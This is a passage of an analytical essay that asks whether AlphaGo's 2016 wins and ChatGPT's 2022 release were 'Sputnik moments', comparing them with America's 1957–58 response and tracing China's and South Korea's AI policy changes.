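# AlphaGo in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022 as "Sputnik moments" for expectations about AI

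## What is a Sputnik moment, and what happened in 2016 and 2022?

A Sputnik moment is an event, usually a technical feat by a rival, that convinces a country it has fallen behind and pushes it to catch up. The name comes from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States responded with new agencies, a new education law and more money for defence. People have since compared two events in artificial intelligence (AI) to Sputnik. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that the public could question on almost any subject.

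Whether either event counts as a "Sputnik moment" depends on which of the phrase's two meanings a writer intends and on what happened in America after Sputnik's launch in October 1957, which historians still debate.

### What Sputnik set off

Sputnik 1 was a harmless metal ball, 22 inches across, with a radio transmitter inside. But most of those who worried reasoned that a rocket able to lift a satellite could also drop a nuclear warhead on the United States, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter of Cornell University Press's *Eisenhower for Our Time*. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite with a dog, Laika, aboard. On 6 December Vanguard, the first American attempt, blew up on its launch pad in front of the press.

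The United States created two agencies and passed a major education law within a year of the first Sputnik launch. In February 1958 the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which took charge of military space work. DARPA's *History and Timeline* ties the agency's founding to the two Sputniks and to a Soviet missile launch around the same time. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which supported the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages and set up a fund for student loans. NASA opened on 1 October.

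Sputnik explains the creation of NASA better than it explains the other changes. As late as February 1958 Eisenhower wanted to leave space to the military, and he changed his mind under pressure from Congress and his own science advisers. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for the education act, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to shift their plans towards mathematics and science. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure then suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and its sponsors renamed it accordingly. Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, partly because of Sputnik and partly because of the Gaither Report, an alarming secret study of Soviet strength that leaked to the newspapers that winter. Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither committee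 in April 1957, six months before the launch.

### How much of a panic was it?

In the traditional account, Sputnik terrified Americans. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, once told it that way in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, writing that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the mood and comparing the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. The historian Robert Divine thought Eisenhower was right to resist hasty measures, but faulted him for failing to persuade Americans that all was well.

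Yanek Mieczkowski, a more recent historian of the episode, argues that the great majority of Americans never panicked. In his view, the crisis came from "elite voices": politicians who saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable, journalists, and a defence industry and scientific community that stood to gain from more government money. Launius seems to have moved partway toward this view. He told Mike Wall of Space.com, for the article *Sputnik Moments*, that nobody was "running around with their hair on fire" after the first satellite, and that real concern began only with Laika's flight and the Vanguard explosion. He may now overstate the calm. He recalled reporters asking Eisenhower a couple of questions about Sputnik at his next press conference and then moving on, but the Cornell chapter quotes a long series of hostile questions.

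The polls mostly support Mieczkowski. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year after the launch at a meeting in Washington, recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national sample, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Baltimore, about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was before the launch, and that share hardly changed afterwards despite the newspaper coverage. According to the record, if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where officials took their cue from the newspapers and assumed that the public felt the same. Another survey, by the pollster Claude Robinson, found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik and 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. In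 Robinson's reading, the fall in Eisenhower's approval, from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, had also come before the launch.

Still, some of the fear was real. In *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, Wilkinson examined newspapers, magazines and readers' letters from late 1957. He agrees that the media did much to create the crisis, but he also found officials and ordinary letter writers who believed the country was in mortal danger. The letter writers were not a random sample of the public, however. The damage was clearer abroad. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported a severe blow to American prestige and worry among allies about the military balance.

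A politician could be sincerely alarmed by Sputnik and also see political advantage in it. Lyndon Johnson was then the Democratic leader in the Senate and a leading candidate for his party's next presidential nomination. He remembered feeling a "profound shock" when he heard the news at his Texas ranch. Seven weeks later he opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes, and by January he was telling his party that whoever won the space race would be "masters of infinity".

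So the original Sputnik moment depended on people in power who had proposals ready and who believed the public was alarmed, or found it useful to say so, whether or not the public was terrified.

### Two meanings of the phrase

A national Sputnik moment, the kind discussed so far, occurs when a foreign technical feat makes a state feel it is behind and the state acts to catch up. In AI, the phrase has a second meaning that depends on a few terms.

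Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go. Most AI in the field's history has been narrow. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this point in 2011 in Dambrot's *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, citing military scheduling, web search and chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Some writers use a stricter definition. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, for instance, describes AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms expert humans in virtually every domain. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used. Surveys of AI researchers often use a stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every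 task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could match people at most intellectual work and still fall short of HLMI because it cost too much to run or could not do physical work such as fixing a roof.

An AGI Sputnik moment is an event that changes people's minds about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming. *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka, traces the term to an interview that Goertzel gave in 2011. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) defines it more carefully as a technical feat after which people no longer regard useful human-level AGI as science fiction, because the prospect of building it in the short or medium term has become "broadly evident to the public and policy makers".

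Under this definition, a Sputnik moment depends on what the public and policy makers come to believe, so a demonstration that only confirmed what specialists already thought would qualify. No country has to fall behind another. The belief could also be wrong, and Goertzel and Pitt discussed a Sputnik moment that proves largely illusory.

Goertzel and Pitt used the idea to predict that a ban on AGI research would be unworkable after such a moment. Some governments might want a ban because of the dangers, but others would continue for the benefits and gain an advantage over countries that had stopped. The technology would also advance faster than negotiators could agree on a treaty. Enforcement would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because other states can detect a nuclear test from far away but would have much more trouble finding a forbidden software project. Goertzel and Pitt thought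 a widely violated ban could be riskier than no ban, since it would shift the work from cooperative countries to "rogue nations" less concerned with ethics. However, if severe technical obstacles stalled progress after the moment, diplomats might have time to build a treaty system.

They did not think an earlier ban was feasible either, because narrow AI was already too useful to give up and nobody could write a rule that separated it from the first steps towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests to distinguish the two and reached no definite conclusion.

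Goertzel and Pitt had a stake in this argument. They were building their own AGI system, OpenCog, and the last of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. According to the LessWrong entry, Goertzel hoped for a Sputnik-like demonstration partly to win funding for OpenCog. Their motives don't affect whether their reasoning about competition between states is sound. Their reasoning about enforcement is more dated. Its examples include a hedge-fund programmer slipping in better code and hackers making video-game characters smarter. One person can write that kind of AI, whereas systems that need very large data centres would be easier to inspect.

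### AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo won its first important match in private in October 2015, beating Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in *Nature*. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

Lee Sedol, with 18 international titles, was a far stronger player. The two sides met in Seoul for five games between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three and with them the match. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo took the last for a final score of 4–1. In May 2017 an improved version played Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, at Wuzhen in eastern China and won 3–0. DeepMind retired it from competition afterwards. (China's State Council issued its New Generation Plan for AI that July.)

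"AlphaGo" therefore refers to a series of shocks over sixteen months that did not all reach the same audience. The *Nature* paper reached specialists first. The Seoul match was first of all a South Korean event, and in the Wuzhen match a Chinese champion lost in China.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Unlike AlphaGo, ChatGPT did not play a match against an opponent. It built on considerable earlier work on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text that people can use for many tasks by giving them written instructions. OpenAI had introduced a very large one, GPT-3, in 2020. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) calls that launch a landmark because the model could handle a wide range of language tasks with little further training for each.

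On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a "research preview" running on GPT-3.5. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a retrospective by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), describes a low-key release of a crude page with a single text box, whose later importance nobody at the time would have dared to assert. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, and paying ChatGPT users could try it the same day. The short interval makes the effects of the two releases hard to separate. A survey or government statement from the summer of 2023 may reflect reactions to the chatbot, to the better model inside it, or to both.

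The national sense of "Sputnik moment" fits these events better for some countries than for others. AlphaGo and ChatGPT were both foreign achievements for South Korea and China, but neither came from a rival of the United States, since an American company owned DeepMind and OpenAI was American. If ChatGPT was a Sputnik moment for Americans, it can only have been one in Goertzel and Pitt's sense.

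### A label that people apply freely

The most prominent recent use of the phrase was about a Chinese language model rather than AlphaGo or ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which approached the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. Within a week the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, fell 17%.

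Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputed the comparison in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources, while DeepSeek still depended on American-made chips. He also argued that launching the first satellite was a single demonstration that only one country could make, whereas AI advances through many small steps, and each side reads the other's research and uses its open-source tools. His case is a good one for the technology but applies less to politics, because a country can act on a gap that hardly exists, as the United States did after Sputnik's launch in 1957. Atalan himself warned that the next Chinese advance might be a Sputnik moment if Washington failed to adapt.

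Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same release. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, judged it in some ways a bigger deal than the original. Alice Han, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, suggested that historians may call AlphaGo the Sputnik moment instead, because in 2016 the Chinese government and technology industry realized that America was ahead. Her version at least fits the analogy, since China is the country that finds itself behind. But she offers it as a closing thought and cites no Chinese decision or document to support it.

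Writers were still disputing the comparison in the summer of 2026. On 2 July, Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, told American readers that today's Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. Eleven days later, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) dismissed such talk as Cold War thinking. In all these cases, calling something a Sputnik moment also means saying that one's government ought to respond. Andreessen used the phrase a week after the release, before anyone could know whether Washington would respond.

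### Four tests

The events of 1957 and 1958 suggest four questions to put to any later candidate.

Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that began in July 1957, and in the week of Sputnik's launch a Soviet scientist hinted at a Washington conference that it was imminent. Gallup found that only about half the public was surprised by the launch. Americans had assumed that their own country would go first. For AI, the best evidence of surprise is what people wrote beforehand, because people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were. In *Will AGI surprise the world?*, an online discussion from years before ChatGPT, one commenter expected the public to treat a smarter "talking box" as a harmless curiosity.

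Two months after the first launch, an estimated 4% of Americans had seen either Sputnik in the sky, though nearly all had heard of them. Most people got their view of the satellite from newspapers and politicians, who therefore had a lot of room to shape it. Watching a Go match on television is more direct contact with the technology, and typing one's own question into a chatbot is more direct still.

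To judge an event's effect, we need to ask who acted and whether they would have acted anyway. Timing alone is weak evidence that an event caused an action, as the education act shows. The event is less likely to be the cause if a plan was already in draft beforehand. The case for it is stronger if officials said at the time that the event had moved them, or if they reversed an earlier position, as Eisenhower did over a civilian space agency. Recollections from years later deserve less weight than either.

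The last question is what people inferred about general AI. In 1957 Americans were frightened because they inferred that if the Soviets could put a satellite overhead, they could also put a warhead on an American city. This was only half right. Soviet rockets were very powerful, partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make their instruments small and light, but their warheads were still too big for the nose cone and their guidance was poor. Someone who watched AlphaGo win, or who got a good answer from ChatGPT, could make a comparable inference from one performance to machines that can do most of what people do. A government can spend heavily on AI without making that inference, because it fears falling behind in narrow systems, so new budgets and strategies are evidence of a national Sputnik moment at most. Evidence of an AGI Sputnik moment has to come from comparing what people expected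 of human-level AI, and when they expected it, before and after the event.

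## Did AlphaGo set off China's AI strategy, and did ChatGPT change it?

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the New Generation Plan), which committed the country to leading the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol sixteen months earlier and Ke Jie less than two months earlier, and many Western writers have treated the plan as China's answer to those defeats. The timing fits, but Chinese ministries were already working on AI before March 2016, just as Eisenhower's officials had begun to plan America's education act of 1958 before Sputnik. AlphaGo probably made the ministries move faster and aim higher, though the direct testimony for this comes from very few people.

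### What the State Council planned

The State Council set three deadlines. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan, then about $22 billion. By 2025 some Chinese technology was to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cited a market-research estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the 2020 target.

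The opening pages of China's AI strategy, translated in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), give the reasons for it, and AlphaGo is not among them. The drafters wrote that developed countries had made AI part of their national strategies and were competing for the lead. China needed new sources of growth and had an ageing population to look after. AI could improve hospitals, courts and city services, and help the authorities keep order. The drafters also conceded that China had few major original results in AI theory and trailed in core algorithms and high-end chips.

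Chen, Yu and Hu interviewed Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science and technology, for the state news agency Xinhua the day after the plan came out (*科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*). He too talked about other governments' strategies and never mentioned Go. His silence is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a Chinese minister would be unlikely to say publicly that a Google program's win at a board game had embarrassed his government into acting. Still, any evidence for that influence has to come from other people.

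### Two professors and an investor

Most of that case comes from two professors whom the New York Times did not name in its story on the New Generation Plan (Mozur 2017). Quartz summarised the story within days, reporting that the professors had advised the government on AI and thought the Go defeats had played a role in its ambitions. Ding gives a stronger version of their testimony, in which they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately.

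Two professors, probably the same ones, had already spoken to the newspaper in May 2017, around the time of the Ke Jie match. According to the passage reposted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, they had consulted on a multibillion-dollar programme that the government was then preparing. If so, Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the plan, and only the match in Seoul could have done so.

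The professors are valuable witnesses because they had seen some of the planning from inside and spoke about a year after the Seoul match, before the story became legend. But nobody outside the newspaper can check who they were, which officials they dealt with or what those officials told them. As academics in the field, they may also have benefited from the idea that the country's leaders were now taking AI seriously. Their account is good evidence that the match shook some officials, but not of what those officials would have done without it.

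Other writers then expanded the claim without finding new witnesses. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), citing the New York Times, said the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. By August, an article posted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) said that the matches had galvanised China's politicians and that the two professors had helped shape the plan itself. A later paper from Harvard's Belfer Center began the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat and drew on a book by Kai-Fu Lee.

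The other main source is a named one, Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and by 2017 managed a venture-capital fund in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. In *Excerpt*, a passage from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he described watching the Ke Jie match from there. To people in Zhongguancun, he wrote, AlphaGo's victories were a challenge and an inspiration, and became China's Sputnik moment. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers had watched the Seoul games and that the country had caught AI "fever" overnight.

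People who repeat Lee's phrase usually drop his qualification. He thought the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik, and he mainly credited it with spurring on the Chinese technology community. He knew its founders, students and investors well, which makes him a good witness to the mood in Zhongguancun. He is a poor witness to the State Council's reasons, because he noted only that the plan came out less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game, and the passage doesn't mention Xi's reaction. The State Council had completed the text by 8 July, six weeks after the match, which is too little time for any government to draft a plan of that size across so many ministries. Lee also had money in Chinese AI companies and was writing for American readers, who would find the comparison with Sputnik flattering to his subject and easy to remember.

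### Policy before and after the match

The plans themselves are easier to date than the officials' states of mind. Ding compiled a list of them, and so did the authors of New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from a Washington think tank. Put together with the two matches and the American reports, the order looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council issues the Internet Plus action plan, which includes AI services and support for leading AI firms |
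| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a robotics plan, with a target of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue the "Internet Plus" AI three-year plan, which aims at a market of hundreds of billions of yuan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science and technology "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
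| February 2017 | The government adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | Premier Li Keqiang includes AI in his annual work report for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the New Generation Plan |

China plainly had an AI policy before AlphaGo played in Seoul. The Internet Plus plan came out three months before AlphaGo's private match against Fan Hui and eight months before the one against Lee. Xi himself had raised the subject earlier still. In an interview for Zhejiang Online's *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, the AI researcher Li Deyi recalled that Xi had spoken about AI to China's two national academies in both 2014 and 2016, and quoted him on the need to improve Chinese robots and win as much of the market as possible. (Li also called 2016 the first year of the AI era, so he did feel that something had changed.)

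The robotics plan and the three-year AI plan followed the Seoul match so quickly that work on them had probably begun before it. Within weeks of the match, *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived", 2016), an article in the Chinese science journal *科技导报*, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, and other departments were already hurrying to draft the three-year plan. They issued it in May. Several agencies had to agree on the text, so they are unlikely to have started from nothing in the second half of March. The match may explain the hurry. The journal's editors saw a connection, since they opened with AlphaGo's two contests against human champions and the new wave of interest in AI that followed.

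China's choice of research priorities in 2016 suggests that AlphaGo did not immediately persuade its leaders to put AI first. In July, four months after the Seoul match, the government announced fifteen new megaprojects, its favoured way of concentrating research money on a few technologies. They included quantum communication, neuroscience and national cyberspace security, but not AI. The State Council's five-year plan for strategic industries, also issued in 2016, did include AI, but ranked it sixth among 69 tasks, behind rural broadband and better radio and television networks.

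Seven months later the government added AI to the megaproject list. This is the nearest Chinese counterpart to Eisenhower's change of mind over a civilian space agency, because officials had settled the list and then reopened it. AI also appeared for the first time in the premier's work report that March, as the Wilson Center (2017), another Washington institute, noted. Chinese officials study the report closely for signs of what their superiors want. The real jump in priority therefore came between July 2016 and March 2017, and any explanation for it has to fit that timing.

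### When did the "AI 2.0" work begin?

The project added to the list in February 2017 came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a body of senior engineers that advises the government. If the academy was already working on AI 2.0 before March 2016, AlphaGo cannot have started the process that led to the New Generation Plan.

The earliest firm date for the project is 1 September 2016, when the academy founded its expert committee, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice about one of the committee's members. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for China to lead in AI by 2030, based on an idea that the country's leadership had approved. The experts planned to work on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence,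 and unmanned systems. This project almost certainly grew into the New Generation Plan, which followed ten months later. The plan includes all five areas in nearly the same words, along with the 2030 deadline, and the academy's Pan Yunhe went on to chair its strategic advisory committee.

The work must have begun before the founding meeting, though, because somebody had to have the idea, write it up and win approval from the leadership. That puts its origin in the summer of 2016 at the latest. One source hints at an earlier start. In 2020, AI researchers from twelve Chinese institutions published a survey of the field in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the AI publication Synced (2020), in its account of the survey, gave the dates of the New Generation Plan as 2015–2030. The State Council published the plan in 2017, so work on it may have begun in 2015. The dates may also simply reflect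 Chinese planners' liking for fifteen-year periods, since the national science plan of 2006 covered fifteen years too.

So the order remains uncertain. The formal commission came after AlphaGo, by about five months, and the idea behind it may have come before.

### Washington's reports and the ministries' rivalry

The Obama administration also published the first of its three AI reports in October 2016. The report put general AI at least decades away. Ding found a large rise in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, at about the same time. The biggest rise of the year had come straight after AlphaGo's victory. By this measure, the match made the larger impression on the public, but search totals don't show what the few hundred people who wrote China's plans were reading.

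Those people probably read the American reports carefully. Ding cited other analysts who had noticed similarities between the reports and the New Generation Plan. He also translated part of a 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and at an institute under China's industry ministry. They described the United States as the country with the most AI strategies and policy reports, and wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a strategy. The Chinese drafters' stated reason, that developed countries had made AI a national strategy, fits the White House reports much better than a Go match. But Ding warned that American analysts may see American influence in Beijing because they expect other governments to think as theirs does. He also misdated both Go matches, putting Lee's in February 2016 and Ke's a year early, but neither error affects the argument.

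The reports can't have started the planning, because the academy had its commission by 1 September. But they could well have affected what happened next, because anyone in Beijing who wanted AI on the megaproject list that winter could point out that the United States now had a strategy and China did not.

A third explanation is competition inside the Chinese government. The three-year plan of May 2016 had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies, led by the powerful economic planning ministry. The New Generation Plan gave the central office to the Ministry of Science and Technology and left the other three out. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), written days after the release, described the science ministry as waning and the plan as clearly its work, a way to stay relevant by tying AI to nearly every other science programme. The ministry had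 also commissioned the academy. Having just seen a stronger ministry issue an AI plan, it had reason to want a bigger one even without AlphaGo.

In the same paper, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology policy at Leiden, disputed the space-race comparison. The moon landing had one simple objective, but the New Generation Plan looked to him like a letter to Santa, full of wishes and with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe offended departments. He traced the plan's approach to the habits of central planning, in which officials identify the country's main problem and then work down through the smaller ones. None of the paper's four contributors mentioned AlphaGo.

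### The army's reading, and a match that China blocked

The best contemporary evidence that AlphaGo influenced anyone in the Chinese state concerns the armed forces. In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, a workshop discussed what the match meant for military command and decision-making. The participants included strategists from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, drew attention to the published summary, and Ding took the example from her work. The organisers named AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in the title, so the connection does not have to be inferred from dates.

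People have compared Go to generalship for centuries. A player has to weigh the whole board and give up ground in one place for an advantage in another, often long before the benefit shows. A program that could do this better than Lee might one day help a commander, so it is easy to see why officers took an interest. Kania told a US congressional commission that the People's Liberation Army expected AI to change the character of warfare from today's "informatized" fighting, built on networks and data, to "intelligentized" fighting.

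Chinese military officers were interested in military AI at least a year before AlphaGo. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its lead over rivals through new technology, and the Chinese military responded by putting more money into AI. AlphaGo later gave officers a vivid example to argue over.

The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the Wuzhen match in May 2017, which Axios described as sparing the public from seeing its champion humiliated. Ding thought wounded national pride was a likely motive, because China invented Go, and he suggested that Chinese leaders had learned from AlphaGo to connect AI with the standing of great powers. Hostility to Google, whose services China had long blocked, could be another motive.

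Whatever the reason, the block on broadcasting the match is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing used AlphaGo to rally the country. Lyndon Johnson opened televised hearings on Sputnik. Chinese leaders had a far better occasion to rally the public, because the best player in the world lost to an American company's machine on Chinese soil weeks before they published their plan.

### Cause, accelerator or justification?

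Even without AlphaGo, China would almost certainly have adopted some kind of national AI plan before long. The government had launched national drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and for big data in 2013, though both petered out, according to the New America essay. It had also issued Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus in 2015, the year before the match. By 2016 Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were spending heavily on AI, and the same essay described the government as joining a trend that private companies had started. Officials even named these companies to a "national team" for projects the companies were already running.

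It is also hard to show that officials mainly used AlphaGo to justify what they already wanted. They may have done so in private, and a ministry short of influence would have had good reason to, but they hardly did so in public. An American newspaper and a book for American readers brought the Sputnik comparison to the world, and American think tanks then repeated it. The comparison was useful to people in the United States who wanted Washington to spend more on AI. The phrase has since become familiar enough that Bingchun Meng, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, used "This is China's Sputnik moment" as the title of an essay on the politics and poetics of AI.

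The evidence best supports the view that AlphaGo sped up China's AI strategy. Planners already working on AI moved faster in the spring of 2016, and within a year of the match the government had raised AI from a sub-heading of internet policy to a national priority. Two advisers thought AlphaGo was part of the reason. They may well be right, but the White House reports and the science ministry's ambitions could explain the timing equally well. At most, AlphaGo plausibly brought the plan forward by a year or two and contributed some of its grand tone. AlphaGo's influence on the military, where officers discussed the match by name within weeks, is better documented but concerned a smaller matter.

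This makes it a rather modest national Sputnik moment, though the original also sped up some plans that officials had already made.

### Beijing after ChatGPT

Chinese officials were much more open about ChatGPT than they had been about AlphaGo. On 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, a reporter asked the science minister, Wang Zhigang, about it at a press conference in Beijing. Wang, who had explained the New Generation Plan in 2017 without mentioning Go, praised the product and made a comparison with football, where everyone dribbles and shoots but it isn't easy to be as good as Messi. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so most of his audience had never been able to use it.

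At the annual political meetings in March, Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, proposed that the country treat AGI as today's "two bombs, one satellite". The phrase refers to China's crash programme to build an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and its first satellite, so his proposal to the government came close to a Chinese Sputnik comparison. However, Zhu had founded his institute in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so he was asking for something he already wanted, as many American scientists did in 1957.

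Then, on 28 April, the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, used one sentence in the public summary of a meeting about the economy to call for attention to developing general AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), for conditions that favour innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. Nobody has pointed to a comparable statement about general AI from that level that AlphaGo prompted.

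The significance of the sentence depends on how *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. It is the normal Chinese term for AGI, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", and a general-purpose AI could be any model that people use for many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Politburo was discussing the economy six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when every large Chinese technology company was racing to produce a chatbot, and its members may have meant only large language models. The measures that Beijing's city government issued in May to promote *tongyong* AI favour this narrower reading, because they dealt largely with what such models need: computing power, training data and places to apply them.

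After ChatGPT's release, Chinese regulators acted faster than planners. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound. The final rules, issued in July, took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer such services to the public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The final text was milder than the draft. Regulators exempted research and products not offered to the public, and they required companies to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their training data rather than guarantee it.

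On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the regulator behind the new rules had already approved rules for "deep synthesis", which covered fake images and voices as well as machine-written text and dialogue. Without ChatGPT, China would still have regulated machine-generated content, perhaps with less urgency and less concern for helping its own companies catch up.

As with AlphaGo, another possible trigger came from the United States. On 7 October 2022 it had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. This gave Chinese leaders a strong reason to worry about AI and about dependence on American technology, even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made people want large models that the chip controls made hard to build, and the effects of the two are now almost impossible to separate.

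Neither event led the State Council to replace the New Generation Plan, whose last deadline is still 2030. Instead, the government added a policy called AI Plus. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name in his March 2024 work report, and the State Council published detailed guidance in August 2025. The policy aims to spread the use of AI throughout science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, much as Internet Plus was meant to do with the internet ten years earlier. The target is more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications in the main areas by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026.

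### Did AGI become a goal of the state?

The targets that China's State Council published after AlphaGo did not involve AGI. The New Generation Plan's deadlines for 2020, 2025 and 2030 concern the size of the industry, the standing of Chinese research, and the use of AI in factories, hospitals, cities and the armed forces. The 2030 goals include breakthroughs in "brain-inspired" and "autonomous" intelligence, which could be read as references to AGI. But they are part of a long list that also includes swarm intelligence and hybrid intelligence, which by definition keeps people in the system.

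The Chinese experts who commented at the time did not draw the larger inference either. The science journal that had reported the drafting of the three-year plan asked Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, what AlphaGo's success meant. He thought that machines were approaching human performance in perception, such as recognising objects and speech, but that researchers were still struggling with human-like cognition. Creative intelligence, with its flashes of insight, was a further stage. According to the article, the age of "weak AI plus" had arrived, in which industry would apply narrow AI everywhere, but the "singularity" had not. The government likewise planned for industry to use narrow AI widely.

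ChatGPT changed the language of China's AI policy more than its targets. After April 2023, officials and city governments used the Chinese term for AGI freely, and researchers such as Zhu could quote the Politburo when they asked for money. But the State Council's next national targets, set in 2025, again measured adoption, and China could meet all of them with systems no more general than those it already had. A government might still pursue AGI without announcing it, through its laboratories or through companies that state the aim openly, as DeepSeek does.

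## What did each shock change in South Korea?

South Korea's president publicly named AlphaGo as a reason to take AI seriously, which no Chinese leader did. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol lost the final game in Seoul, Park Geun-hye said in a speech that Koreans were "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock", because it had taught them the importance of AI before it was too late. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post that quotes the journal *Nature*, includes the passage. At the same time, her government promised 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI by 2020.

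The country had taken the defeat hard. Go, or *baduk* in Korean, is a source of national pride, and Lee had lost at a hotel in central Seoul. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* (2017) cited a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that the night had been gloomy and many people drank. According to Behind the Black, other headlines expressed concern that South Korea was falling behind in a crucial growth industry. The government acted on this concern about falling behind, which is the kind that makes a national Sputnik moment.

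### How much of the trillion won was new?

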